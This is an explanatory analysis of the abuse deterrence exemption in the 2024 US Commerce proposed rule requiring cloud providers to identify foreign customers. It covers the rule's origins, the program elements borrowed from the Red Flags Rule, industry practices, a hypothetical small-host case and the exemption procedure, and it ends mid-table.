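# The abuse deterrence exemption in the 2024 US proposal on cloud customer identification

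## The duty to identify cloud customers and where the exemption came from

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting out computing power, storage or networks on which customers run software of their own choosing. On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American IaaS providers to identify their foreign customers, a duty known in banking as "know your customer". The rule would add sections 7.300 to 7.310 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

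Under one of those sections, 7.306, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification duty if the provider ran an adequate written program to detect, prevent and mitigate abuse of its services. Commerce called this an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (a deterrence program, for short). In effect, a provider could offer to watch closely for misuse of its servers instead of documenting who rented them. Neither the duty nor the exemption has taken effect.

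### Rented servers and lost trails

Opening a cloud account requires little information. When Commerce asked about the industry's practices in 2021, commenters replied that providers had no uniform set of details they collected at sign-up, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also runs export controls, proposed the rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The notice outlines how foreign attackers exploit the ease of opening accounts. An attacker rents a server from a US provider and uses it to steal trade secrets or personal data, to spy, or to target critical infrastructure. The attacker then drops the server and rents another, possibly from a different US company.

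Investigators move more slowly than that. To learn who rented a machine, they generally have to serve the provider with compulsory legal process, such as a subpoena or a warrant, and wait for an answer. By then the attacker may have moved to new servers and destroyed the evidence on the old ones. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), which is Executive Order 13984 and the origin of the scheme, gave this problem as a reason for acting. Even a prompt answer may not identify the attacker if the provider has only a throwaway email address on record.

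An attacker can also rent from a foreign reseller, a foreign person who holds an account with a US provider in order to resell its cloud services. The US provider's customer is then the reseller, which might keep no record of its own customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said that when attackers move between rented servers, the government finds it harder to work out who the victims are and to help them defend their networks.

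Identity checks would address only part of this problem. They are meant to give investigators a usable record, and they may deter some attackers who do not want to leave one, but they do not in themselves slow attackers' moves from one server to the next. The proposed rule's stated purposes included both making it easier for law enforcement to request records and preventing foreign persons from using US cloud services for malicious activity. A deterrence program serves the second purpose fairly directly, but it serves the first only if the provider keeps good records and is willing to hand them over, which is one reason the exemption was contentious.

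### What the proposed rule would demand

The duty would fall on any "US person" offering IaaS, including companies organized under US law and their foreign branches. American resellers would count as providers themselves, but foreign subsidiaries of US companies would not. The services covered would include virtual servers, whole physical machines and free trials. Commerce interpreted its definition to include content delivery networks (which store copies of web pages close to users), proxy services and domain name resolution, but not domain name registration.

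Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program, a set of procedures for collecting customers' details and verifying the identities of foreign customers. The provider would first have to determine whether the customer and every beneficial owner are US persons, according to the rule's text as reproduced in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents. A beneficial owner is an individual who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. The rule would apply to any account with a foreign customer or beneficial owner, but not to other accounts. Providers would owe "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person, so they could not accept the claim unchecked.

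Providers would therefore have to collect some data from every new customer, even though the duty is aimed at foreign ones. How much is unclear, because the preamble and the rule's text differ. In the preamble, Commerce wrote that providers would collect the minimum set of data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. In the rule's text, the minimum set applies only to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, providers would collect whatever they need to determine whether the customer or any beneficial owner is foreign.

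The minimum set itself was as follows:

- full legal or business name;
- street address or principal place of business, and the locations from which the customer will use the service;
- for companies and similar bodies, the jurisdiction of incorporation and the names of beneficial owners;
- means and source of payment, down to card numbers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses;
- email address and telephone number;
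- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

The last item requires a provider to log every access for as long as the account is open, whereas it can collect a name once, at sign-up. Commerce left out one item that Trump's order had listed among the records to keep, the national identification number. After public feedback, the department had concluded that checking these numbers would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to verify identity.

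Commerce proposed "risk-based" verification and prescribed no particular document or technique. A provider could use documents, other methods, or both, as long as it formed a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. The text places verification before the account opens, but the program also had to set terms for using an account while verification was still under way, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow this early access at all. The program also had to cover when to refuse or close an account after a failed check, and what redress to offer an honest customer who could not pass.

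Providers would keep the identifying information, a copy or description of any document they relied on, the methods and results of their checks, and an account of how they resolved discrepancies. They would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce chose this period so that law enforcement could still obtain the records if suspicion arose later. Employees without a need to know, and outsiders generally, would have no access to the records, but these limits would not stop providers from sharing threat information with each other.

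Then came reporting. Every year each provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its program, and would attest that it had tracked how often it failed to verify a customer and had recorded what became of each case. The certification form asked for a good deal besides:

- the number of IaaS customers;
- the number and locations of foreign beneficial owners;
- a list of all foreign resellers;
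- for unverified foreign customers, the date on which the provider would cut them off;
- a description of the tools the provider used to detect malicious activity.

Because of that last item, even a provider that was not seeking an exemption would have to tell the government something about how it looked for abuse.

The provider had to make sure that each of its foreign resellers maintained its own identification program, and had to collect and submit the resellers' certifications along with its own. If Commerce asked for a reseller's written program, the provider had ten calendar days to produce it. If there was evidence that a reseller was not running its program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the provider had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It had to end the relationship within 30 calendar days of learning that the reseller had not fixed the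 problem. In the preamble, Commerce acknowledged that this could cause contractual difficulties and asked for comments on them.

Commerce could inspect programs, assess compliance based on its own view of the risks, and request audits. Violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. The department expected to require compliance within a year of any final rule.

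An exemption under section 7.306 would free a provider from the identification program and the annual certification, which make up most of the requirements listed above. Exempt providers would still be subject to the proposed rule's penalties, and a separate section would still require them to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks.

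### From one clause to a program

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order did not bind cloud companies directly. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations within 180 days, by mid-July 2021, but Commerce took three years. Robert O'Brien (2021), then the national security adviser, was therefore premature in announcing that the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

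The exemption originated in section 1(c) of Trump's order, which required that the regulations let the Secretary exempt any provider, or any specific type of account or lessee (the customer renting the service), under standards the Secretary would set. The Secretary first had to consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The standards "may include a finding" that the provider, account or lessee follows "security best practices to otherwise deter abuse of IaaS products".

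The word "may" in that sentence made the finding optional, so Commerce could have based exemptions on some other ground, such as the low risk of a given type of account. The most natural reading of "otherwise" is that checking identities is one way to deter abuse and good security practice is another. The order did not define "security best practices" or indicate how a provider would prove that it followed them.

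The Department of Commerce sought public comment on the question in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice dated 24 September, and received 21 comments. Many commenters hoped the department would publish best practices that providers could adopt to avoid the cost of compliance. Others preferred to limit the rule to the products that attackers use most. Some wanted no exemptions at all because they thought exempting providers would defeat the purpose of the order. Several also doubted the main duty because they expected capable attackers to get around identity checks anyway.

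By 2023 the exemption was part of the Biden administration's cybersecurity planning. A government implementation plan for the National Cybersecurity Strategy, in a copy kept by the Cyber Policy Portal, assigned Commerce to propose requirements for providers and standards for deciding "what risk-based prevention approach is sufficient to qualify for an exemption". This wording is narrower than the open-ended "security best practices" in section 1(c), because it Calls for an approach to prevention that is scaled to risk and that an official could judge sufficient or insufficient. The draft rule reached the White House budget office for review on 16 August 2023, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends EO 13984 Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities NPRM to OMB* (2023) recorded the next day. Also in 2023, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), an industry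 advisory body, reported on foreign abuse of US infrastructure and addressed the exemption in its Recommendation 4.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which introduced the AI training reports and the express duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers. The order also let the Secretary exempt a provider with respect to a specific foreign reseller, which section 1(c) had not mentioned.

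In January 2024, Commerce kept the existing power to exempt and the existing phrase "security best practices", and added nearly everything a provider would need to use them. Trump had written that the standards "may include" a finding, which is the Secretary's formal decision that a provider or reseller follows security best practices to deter abuse. Commerce wrote that they "will include" one, making the finding a fixed part of the process. It tied the finding to a written deterrence program built around "red flags", meaning patterns, practices or specific activities that indicate possible malicious cyber activity. It also added an application procedure, a list of factors for the Secretary to weigh, annual notifications and a power of revocation.

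Two of those factors concerned activity outside the provider's own program. One was participation in a consortium of providers that would share signs of abuse without exposing customer data. The other was voluntary cooperation with law enforcement in providing forensic information. The second partly addresses the worry about investigators' records, although voluntary help with identified incidents is weaker than a standing duty to keep a verified file on every foreign customer.

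Commerce had not settled the matter, and in the same notice it asked whether there were existing security best practices that the Secretary could refer to when granting future exemptions. It gave better management of event logs (the records of what happens on a provider's systems and networks) as an example. It also asked whether some "safe harbor" activities could form the basis of an exemption program. A provider reading the proposal in early 2024 would therefore have known what kind of document to write, but much less about the standard it had to meet.

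### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The proposal does not appear to have been finalized or formally withdrawn since comments closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the specific instructions on AI training reports and foreign resellers, but Executive Order 13984 remains in force. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice of 24 March 2026, Trump extended the underlying emergency for a year and named both orders among the steps taken under it, marking only 14110 as revoked. Commerce therefore still has its instruction to regulate and its section 1(c) power to exempt. Its recent work on cloud access has instead amended the export control regulations,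 a separate body of law from the one the 2024 proposal would change. An interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out in detail, requires export licences for advanced chips destined for data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

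## What an abuse deterrence program had to contain

A provider that wanted the exemption would first have needed a written deterrence program that met section 7.306(b) of the proposed rule. Having a program was optional, since the rule provided only that each provider "may develop, document, and implement" one. If a provider chose to have one, the program "must include reasonable policies and procedures" to identify, detect and respond to red flags and to keep the program current, and the provider had to put someone senior in charge of it. The program also had to suit the provider's size and complexity and the nature and scope of its products, so a hosting firm with ten employees could have proposed a much simpler program than a global cloud company.

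The program had to cover the provider's own accounts and those of its foreign resellers. It targeted "malicious cyber-enabled activities", which the rule's text, as AGORA reproduces it, defines broadly as unlawful attempts to compromise or impair computers, networks or the information on them. The definition does not depend on nationality, so a deterrence program would have watched for abuse by anyone, not only by the foreign customers an identification program is concerned with. Industry advisers preferred that approach. The working draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that companies cannot quickly and accurately tell foreign users from domestic ones, and that solutions should address abuse whoever commits it.

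### The five parts of a program

To identify red flags, a provider would have written down which warning signs matter for the accounts it sells. Commerce wanted it to consider risk factors, sources of red flags and categories of red flags, and gave examples of each. The risk factors were the types of account on offer, the ways customers open and reach them, the provider's methods of monitoring them, and its experience of malicious activity. A host that opens accounts automatically for anyone with a payment card runs different risks from one that signs yearly contracts with hospitals. The suggested sources were past incidents, known attack methods, vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit, and alerts or better analytic tools from outside, including from the consortium. The categories were:

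- suspicious personal information or identity evidence;
- suspicious or anomalous activity on an account;
- notices from customers, victims of identity theft, law enforcement or others about possible fraud, abuse, compromised accounts or new vulnerabilities.

A provider would have had to consider risk factors, sources and categories in some form, because "including considering" depends on "must include". But the items listed under each heading were only examples, introduced by "such as", so a provider could have replaced them with others that suited its business better.

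The proposal covered detection in one sentence, which required the provider to detect the red flags in its program, "including by implementing privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics methods as feasible". These are techniques for analysing data, possibly from several companies, without linking it to individuals or devices more than the system needs to work. "Including by" is firmer than "such as", and most naturally means that a provider had to use these methods where it could. Commerce did not explain who would decide what was feasible, and it set no requirements for logs, alert thresholds or speed.

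The provider then had to "respond appropriately" to whatever it detected. Commerce listed nine responses that this "may include":

- monitoring the account for signs of malicious activity;
- contacting the customer;
- changing passwords, security codes or other means of access;
- reopening the account under a new number;
- refusing to open a new account;
- closing or suspending an existing one;
- accepting only certain trusted methods of payment;
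- notifying law enforcement;
- determining that no response, or a different one, is warranted.

None of the nine items is compulsory, not even notifying law enforcement. The last item keeps the list open and allows for false alarms, but it still calls for a decision, and a provider that never looked at an alert has not made one. Commerce did not expressly require providers to record these decisions, but a provider that might later have to defend its program would have had good reason to do so.

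The provider also had to update the program "regularly" as risks changed, though Commerce gave no interval. Reasons to update included the provider's own experience, new attack methods, new defences, new types of account and changes in the business, such as a merger or a new reseller arrangement.

The administrative duties are the paragraph's firmest requirements because it does not list them as examples after "such as". The board, one of its committees or a designated senior manager had to approve the first written version of the program and stay involved in running it. The provider had to train staff "as necessary" and exercise "appropriate and effective oversight" of its reseller arrangements. Paragraph (c) of the same section also required providers to document within the program how they used what they learned from the consortium, although joining it was only one factor in Commerce's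 decision.

Commerce gave the most detail on who approves the document and the least on how a provider would catch an attacker. It set no minimum period for keeping logs or other records under a deterrence program, but required providers to keep records under an identification program for at least two years.

### A template from consumer credit

Much of this wording closely follows the Red Flags Rule, an older federal rule against identity theft. The rule, reproduced with its official guidelines in eCFR's *Identity Theft Rules* (2007), requires banks and certain creditors to run a written identity theft prevention program. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several other agencies enforce it. Commerce's definition of a red flag is the same as the rule's, except that it ends with "malicious cyber-enabled activities" instead of "identity theft". The rest of the two texts is almost as similar.

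| | Red Flags Rule and guidelines | Section 7.306(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandatory for firms with covered accounts | Optional route to an exemption |
| Risk factors | Four | Nearly the same four, plus how the provider monitors accounts |
| Sources of red flags | Incidents, methods, supervisory guidance | Incidents, methods, vulnerabilities, outside alerts |
| Categories | Five, including alerts from credit bureaus | Three |
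| Detection | Verify new customers' identities; authenticate existing customers, monitor transactions and check address changes | Privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics, as feasible |
| Responses | Nine, including not collecting a debt | Nine, with trusted payment methods in place of debt collection |
| Updating | "Periodically", with five example factors | "Regularly", with nearly the same five |
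| Outside parties | Oversight of service providers | Oversight of resellers |
| Sample red flags | 26 | None |

In the preamble, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security noted that its definition of "knowledge" resembles the one in the export control regulations, but it gave no source for its definition of a red flag and never mentioned the identity-theft rule. The borrowing from that rule is therefore inferred from the wording. The inference is strong, because two drafters working independently would be very unlikely to list nine responses in nearly the same order, including one about reopening an account with a new number.

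The most important change was to detection. The identity-theft guidelines suggest that a bank detect red flags by obtaining identifying information and verifying the identity of anyone who opens an account, for example by following the customer identification rules for banks. That passage would have made little sense in an exemption from customer identification, and Commerce left it out without adding anything equally concrete.

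Commerce also dropped much of what helps a business apply the older rule. Section 7.306(b) has no equivalent of the older rule's 26 sample red flags, such as an application that appears to have been torn up and reassembled, an address that turns out to be a prison, or a phone number that many other applicants have also given. It also lacks the guidelines on responding in proportion to the risk and having staff report at least once a year on how well the program works.

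The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of hosting companies, data centers and domain name businesses, asked Commerce for examples of specific red flags and of reseller arrangements it would consider effective. Commerce had considered adopting its own red flags for a different purpose. It asked commenters which ones, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign person was training an AI model covered by the reporting duty.

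The older rule was a sensible model in one respect, because the FTC tells businesses that a program can be short if the risk is low. Such a program might focus on what to do when a customer or the police report a misused identity, though it must still be in writing and have senior approval. A small host with little history of abuse could have complied with a modest document if Commerce had read its own text the same way, but Commerce gave no assurance that it would.

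### How rented servers differ from credit accounts

Identity theft usually has a victim the bank can find, the person whose name or account the thief used, and that person often notices and complains. When an attacker rents a server, the account holder may be the attacker, and the victims are on other networks and may not know which provider's machine is attacking them. Several of the borrowed responses suit only one of these situations. Changing passwords and issuing a new account number help an honest customer whose account someone has hijacked, but a new account number achieves nothing if the customer is the attacker. NSTAC observed that companies use different processes to detect fraud at account opening and takeovers of existing accounts. Commerce's list includes responses to both without distinguishing them.

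A provider also sees less of what its customers do than a bank does. A bank can see each payment, and several of the sample red flags depend on that, such as a new credit line spent mostly on cash advances or jewelry. According to NSTAC, most IaaS providers have no access to the programs customers run on their servers. They can see how many machines a customer rents, how much traffic flows and whether the customer pays its bills, but they have to infer the rest.

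Those inferences are hard to make because unusual behavior is common among honest customers. A sudden jump in spending is a reasonable warning sign on a credit card, but many companies rent servers so that they can go from two machines to two hundred for an afternoon. A burst of activity therefore means little without some other sign of trouble. Some of the credit rule's warning signs, such as a missed first payment or mail that keeps coming back, also take weeks to appear, which is too slow for attackers who soon abandon their servers.

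Resellers raise a different difficulty because they have customers of their own, whereas the service providers in the identity-theft rule work for the bank, which can tell them by contract which red flags to look for. Kelly and Saade (2025), in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, point out that resellers typically hold their customers' subscriber details but cannot see what those customers do. The company that owns the servers can see the activity but typically lacks the details. Spotting a customer whose stated details do not fit its behavior can therefore take information from both firms, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cautioned that resellers guard their customer information as a commercial asset. Kelly and Saade suggest that the original provider could run a deterrence program for its resellers as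 a service. That would be practical, but it would make a reseller's exemption depend on its supplier.

Under another system from finance, banks report suspicious activity to the government. NSTAC had recommended further study before anyone applied that system to cybersecurity, partly because nobody had told the committee what activity would be suspicious enough to report. Section 7.306(b) does not create such a reporting system, but it also leaves open what counts as suspicious, so each provider would have had to decide for itself.

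### What providers already do

Many providers were already running programs against fraud and abuse. Companies told NSTAC that prevention usually starts at sign-up. They block automated account creation, screen for known bad actors and work with payment processors to catch false identities and stolen payment details. Some collect a name, address, email address or phone number and compare them with other data. They may refuse an account if the mailing address is in one place and the IP address or phone number is in another. Kelly and Saade describe providers combining such details into a "fingerprint" of the user and the device. If the details look risky, the provider adds steps to the sign-up, such as asking the customer to turn off a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's true location. Some providers ask customers to show government identification on camera, and in rare cases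 a provider hires a specialist firm to verify identity in full. AI-generated documents, faces and voices are making these checks less reliable.

Some providers limit how much computing power a new customer can rent and raise the limit as they come to trust the customer. An attacker who can start only two machines on the first day can do less damage before someone notices. Some providers also vary what customers may do depending on how they pay.

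Companies told NSTAC that they monitor for abuse with machine learning models trained on past accounts, labelled by whether they later proved abusive. They use the models to reject new customers or give them a trust score. They also watch usage patterns, billing history and abuse reports from outsiders. Other controls apply automatically to all customers. Providers may block the port that servers use to send unsecured mail, which hampers spammers, or cut connections to machines known to direct attacks. Kelly and Saade recommend paying particular attention to accounts that are new, long idle or similar to earlier abusive ones.

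When an alert looks serious, a provider may restrict or block the account while it investigates. If it confirms abuse, it can suspend the account and stop the customer from coming back. Companies typically do this without government involvement or legal process. NSTAC lists more demanding practices for resellers, including identity checks, risk scoring and sales only through authorized channels.

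Before Kelly and Saade's study began, several providers had drafted a list of best practices. Kelly and Saade edited the list and endorsed it. It covers much of the same ground as section 7.306(b) but is more specific. A provider should:

- forbid malicious activity in its terms of service and enforce the ban;
- give outsiders an easy way to report abuse, and act on the reports promptly;
- maintain procedures for lawful government requests for data;
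- assess new accounts for fraud, and evaluate the riskier ones further before giving them resources;
- write down how it detects and handles abuse, and measure whether abuse is falling;
- refuse payment methods that increase anonymity, such as prepaid cards and cryptocurrency, unless they come through an accredited platform that must itself identify its customers;
- hold resellers to account for patterns of abuse;
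- cooperate with other companies and with government.

The providers' list improves on Commerce's text most by adding a duty to measure results. Under section 7.306(b), a provider could have kept its program approved, staffed and up to date without checking whether it reduced abuse. Commerce's text is stronger on governance, since the providers' list omits board approval and staff training.

This evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. NSTAC relied on briefings, and Kelly and Saade relied on a working group made up mainly of providers, with part of the funding from Microsoft. The two reports establish that such practices exist, but neither measures how much abuse they prevent. NSTAC also found that providers apply these practices unevenly and that sophisticated attackers still get through. A deterrence program built on current practice would have been feasible for many companies,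 but it is much less certain how much abuse it would have deterred.

### An invented case

A hypothetical firm with twelve employees rents out virtual servers by the hour. Anyone with a payment card can open an account in a few minutes. The previous year, a customer with a stolen card rented forty servers overnight and used them to guess passwords on other companies' systems. The firm has no board, so its founder approves the written program as the designated senior manager.

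The firm bases its red flags on how customers open accounts and what went wrong the previous year. They include conflicting location details and a request for more than ten servers within a day of sign-up. Neither is rare among honest customers, so the program treats the combination as the serious signal.

Suppose a new customer gives a billing address in Portugal, pays with a card issued in Canada and connects from Singapore. Twenty-five minutes later, the customer requests thirty servers. The firm's software detects both red flags, allows five servers and holds the rest. An on-call engineer emails the customer to ask what the servers are for.

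Suppose the customer answers within the hour. It is a small games studio with a Canadian owner, and its developer is traveling and wants to test a launch under heavy load. The payment processor confirms the card. The engineer lifts the limit and notes why the firm is taking no further action, which is the ninth response on Commerce's list.

Suppose instead that nobody answers, and the next morning a hospital reports attempts from one of the five servers to guess its staff's passwords. The firm suspends the account, blocks the card, saves the logs and notifies the FBI. The rule would have required the firm to respond appropriately, but not to take any of these particular measures.

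Afterwards the firm updates its program. Accounts with conflicting locations now start with one server instead of five, and the sign-up page asks new customers how many machines they expect to need. The founder reviews the case and has the support staff practice handling a similar one. They also realize that if the customer had come through a reseller, the firm would have seen the burst of servers but not the billing address or the card. The firm therefore adds a clause to its reseller contracts requiring resellers to answer abuse queries within two hours.

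The firm could do all of this with ordinary tools. But it chose every number in the program itself, and it could not have known whether a US official would have found five servers too generous. In the second version of events, it also stopped the attack without learning who the customer was. It had only an email address, an IP address that may have belonged to a VPN, and the details of a card that may have been stolen.

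### Does the program presuppose collecting identities?

The firm's most useful red flag depended on personal information, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to this reliance. One of Commerce's red-flag categories is the presentation of "suspicious personally identifiable information or identity evidence". The Coalition argued that a provider could consider this only if it already collected such information routinely. It said this would bring back the problems of the identification program and negate "the benefit of the 'exemption'".

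The objection overstates what the text required of a provider. The Coalition called the item a "risk factor" that providers are required to consider. The rule lists it after "such as," as an example of a category of red flags, and a provider had to identify only the red flags relevant to its own accounts. A provider that collected no identity evidence could have explained why the category did not apply and relied on account activity and outside reports. Commerce also left out the one passage in its apparent model that told banks to detect red flags by verifying identity, which supports this reading.

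A provider can also spot suspicious information without collecting much of it. The hypothetical firm compared three countries that it could identify from an ordinary card payment and an internet connection. It did not ask for a passport, look for beneficial owners or try to establish whether the customer was foreign, and the exemption would have spared it such checks.

The Coalition's worry is more convincing as a prediction of how providers would behave. Commerce gave only three example categories, and a company applying to an official with wide discretion might not want to explain why it had skipped one. Identity also comes up elsewhere in the proposal. Exempt providers would have had to keep updating their programs as the "threat landscape" changed, and the rule defines that term by reference to procedures for establishing each account owner's true identity. Commerce appears to have written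 this definition for the identification program and then reused it, but a cautious lawyer would still take it into account.

The duty to report AI training had a more direct effect, and no provider would have been exempt from it. A provider cannot report that a foreign person is training a model unless it can tell which customers are foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expected each report to include the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. President Trump has since revoked the order behind this duty, so a future rule might not include it.

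Providers that sell servers to nearly anonymous customers, for example those who give only an email address and pay in cryptocurrency, would have had the most to lose. They could have left identity evidence out of their programs and still complied with the text. But they would have had few other signals to use at sign-up, and the industry's own list of best practices advises against anonymous payment unless the money passes through a platform that identifies its users. A provider that followed that advice would have relied on banks and payment companies to check identities and would not have needed to do so itself.

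## How Commerce would grant, supervise and withdraw an exemption

To be exempt, a provider would have had to run a deterrence program and ask the Secretary for a finding. Under section 7.306(b), the Secretary "may" make that finding for a provider with a qualifying program, so the Secretary could have refused a provider that met every requirement in the section.

### From application to finding

Paragraph (e) covers the procedure in a few sentences. The provider first sends Commerce a written description of its program. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the final rule to name an email address for these submissions, but it proposed no form and did not list the evidence to attach. By comparison, the certification form for an identification program has sixteen numbered items. An applicant would not have known whether officials wanted a short summary or the whole program, including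 alert settings and incident records.

The Secretary would then review the submission and could ask the provider for more information. Commerce had considered firmer checks in its 2021 advance notice, where it asked whether to let providers assess themselves, what documents they should then supply, and whether an independent third party should verify their compliance. Under the 2024 proposal, officials would rely on the provider's own description and any further information they request. Commerce raised third-party audits again in 2024, but only for identification programs.

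Before making a finding, the Secretary has to consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, or their designees. These officials oversee agencies that track or investigate foreign hackers, so they might know of abuse on a provider's servers that the provider has missed. They cannot veto the finding, and Commerce made no provision for the provider to see or respond to what they contribute.

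The opening sentence of paragraph (e) calls for consulting the same four officials "or, as the Secretary deems appropriate," the heads of other departments, which seems to let the Secretary pick substitutes. That reading would probably fail, because both the later step in the same paragraph and section 1(c) of Executive Order 13984 name the four without offering an alternative.

Commerce set itself no deadline at any stage, so an application for an exemption could wait indefinitely. A provider would have ten calendar days to hand over its identification program on request. The year that Commerce expected to allow for setting up the program would also continue to run while an application was pending. For that reason, the Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), asked Commerce to pause this period for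 providers making a good-faith effort to qualify.

Commerce estimated that reviewing paperwork under the rule would cost the government $409,200. It assumed 500 notifications, each reviewed by two officials who would spend an average of ten hours apiece. At the stated wage of $102.30 an hour, those figures multiply to $1,023,000. Commerce did not specify whether the 500 notifications included exemption applications. In the same notice, it presented the exemption as a way to reduce costs, since providers could decide which route was less burdensome. But it did not estimate what an application would cost a company, because its analysis assumes that every company runs an identification program.

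### The five factors

The Secretary's finding would rest on five factors:

- whether the program's size and complexity suit the nature and scope of the provider's products;
- whether its ability to deter, detect and respond to red flags is "sufficiently robust";
- whether the provider's oversight of its resellers is effective;
- how far the provider cooperates with law enforcement by supplying forensic information about identified malicious activity;
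- whether the provider takes part in the collaborative efforts described in section 7.306(c), meaning the consortium.

None of these factors has a weight, threshold or metric. Commerce did not say whether strength on one factor could make up for weakness on another, or whether failing a single factor would lead it to reject an application.

The rest of the section answers some of this. Paragraph (b) already requires a deterrence program to be of a suitable size and to oversee resellers effectively, so a provider that fell short on either would arguably have no qualifying program to submit. Paragraph (b) also ties the program to the provider's size as well as its products, while the factor mentions only products. The omission looks like a drafting slip. It might have worried a small firm with a wide range of products, but the program must still be consistent with paragraph (b).

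Commerce described law enforcement cooperation and consortium membership each as "one factor", which suggests that neither was required for an exemption. But a provider that stayed out of the consortium could not have known how much this would count against it. Cooperation is also hard to assess. Paragraph (d) calls it voluntary, yet the Secretary would weigh how much a provider cooperates, and a young company that investigators have never contacted has no record of cooperation to show.

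Robustness is the hardest factor to apply. Paragraph (b) requires only "reasonable policies and procedures", which an official can check by reading a document, but whether a program is robust enough seems to depend more on how well it works. The federal plan kept by the Cyber Policy Portal had promised standards for what counts as "sufficient", but Commerce retained the word without supplying a standard.

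Simple statistics would not have shown whether a provider deters abuse well. A provider that closed 3,000 abusive accounts last year may be good at catching attackers, or it may attract a lot of them. The time between a complaint and a suspension is a better measure, since attackers soon move on, but a provider can shorten it by suspending honest customers too. Commerce could still have learned something by comparing these figures across similar companies, but it did not propose to collect them.

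Under the proposed text, two officials could defend different views of the hypothetical twelve-employee firm. In the version where a hospital reported the attack, one might conclude that the firm's program contained the damage and that the firm learned from the attack. The other might object that the firm noticed nothing until a victim called.

Paragraph (e) appears to limit the Secretary to the five criteria it lists, so the Secretary could not openly refuse an application on some unrelated ground. By contrast, in deciding on special measures (orders to bar or restrict cloud access for particular foreign persons or jurisdictions), the Secretary could consider any information that seemed relevant. In choosing which identification programs to assess, Commerce could use criteria "including, but not limited to" those in the rule, a phrase that paragraph (e) lacks. In practice the limit in paragraph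 (e) would have been weak, because nearly any security concern could be classed under robustness.

The preamble does not resolve much of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote there that a provider would be exempt if the Secretary found that its program incorporated security best practices to deter abuse. That would make best practices the test, but the five factors do not mention them and Commerce had not chosen any. In 2021 Commerce had asked which industry standards it should use, how well they deter abuse by foreign attackers, and whether they would need adapting. It had also asked how a framework of best practices could keep up with changing threats while leaving companies flexibility. In 2024 it was still asking for best practices that the Secretary might refer to "in the future".

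In 2024 Commerce asked about "safe harbor" activities, which suggested a rather different system. A safe harbor is a defined set of actions that protects anyone who takes them. If Commerce had adopted one, a provider could have checked its own position against a list before applying, rather than waiting for an official to judge it under the five factors. The Institute for Security and Technology asked for something in between, a statement of the minimum elements against which Commerce would evaluate applications.

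### Who could be exempt

Paragraph (a) would let the Secretary exempt a US provider, a specific type of account or lessee, or a specific foreign reseller. Providers, including US resellers, could apply for an exemption on their own behalf.

A foreign reseller could not apply for an exemption itself. Its US provider would have to apply, and a favorable finding would free that provider from its duties "with regard to that specific foreign reseller". A reseller that buys from two American companies would therefore seem to need an application from each. A provider would need a separate finding for each of its foreign resellers to be free of the reseller duties altogether.

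Under paragraphs (b) and (e), a provider's exemption does not extend to its resellers. An exempt provider could therefore skip identity checks on its direct foreign customers but still have to cut off a foreign reseller that skipped such checks. This difference makes some sense because a provider typically knows less about its resellers' customers than about its own.

Commerce lost its explicit power to exempt a provider for one particular reseller when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, as recorded in a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2025). Commerce could perhaps argue that reseller accounts are a type of account under section 1(c), but exempting them one by one would stretch the meaning of "type of account".

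Exemptions for types of account or lessee were barely usable as drafted. According to the preamble, a provider could request one in a written submission. But paragraph (e) provides for submissions only from a provider seeking to exempt itself or one of its foreign resellers, and paragraph (b) attaches no consequence to a finding about a type of account. The required finding is also hard to apply to an account. The Secretary would have to find that the account or lessee "implements security best practices", but the rule defines an account as a formal business relationship, which cannot implement anything. A lessee can implement them, and hospitals or banks that already follow strict security rules might have qualified as a type, though Commerce gave no examples.

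In 2021, Commerce also asked what it should consider when exempting types of account or lessee, and whether it should grant partial exemptions, for instance from the first identity check but not from ongoing ones. The 2024 text contains no criteria for exempting types of account or lessee, and no partial exemption of that kind.

### What an exemption would cover

Commerce described the scope of a provider's exemption in four ways, three in the rule's text and one in the preamble.

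| Section | Paragraph (a) | Paragraph (b) | Paragraph (e) | Preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.302, identification program | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 7.303, foreign resellers | Exempt | Still applies | Still applies | Exempt |
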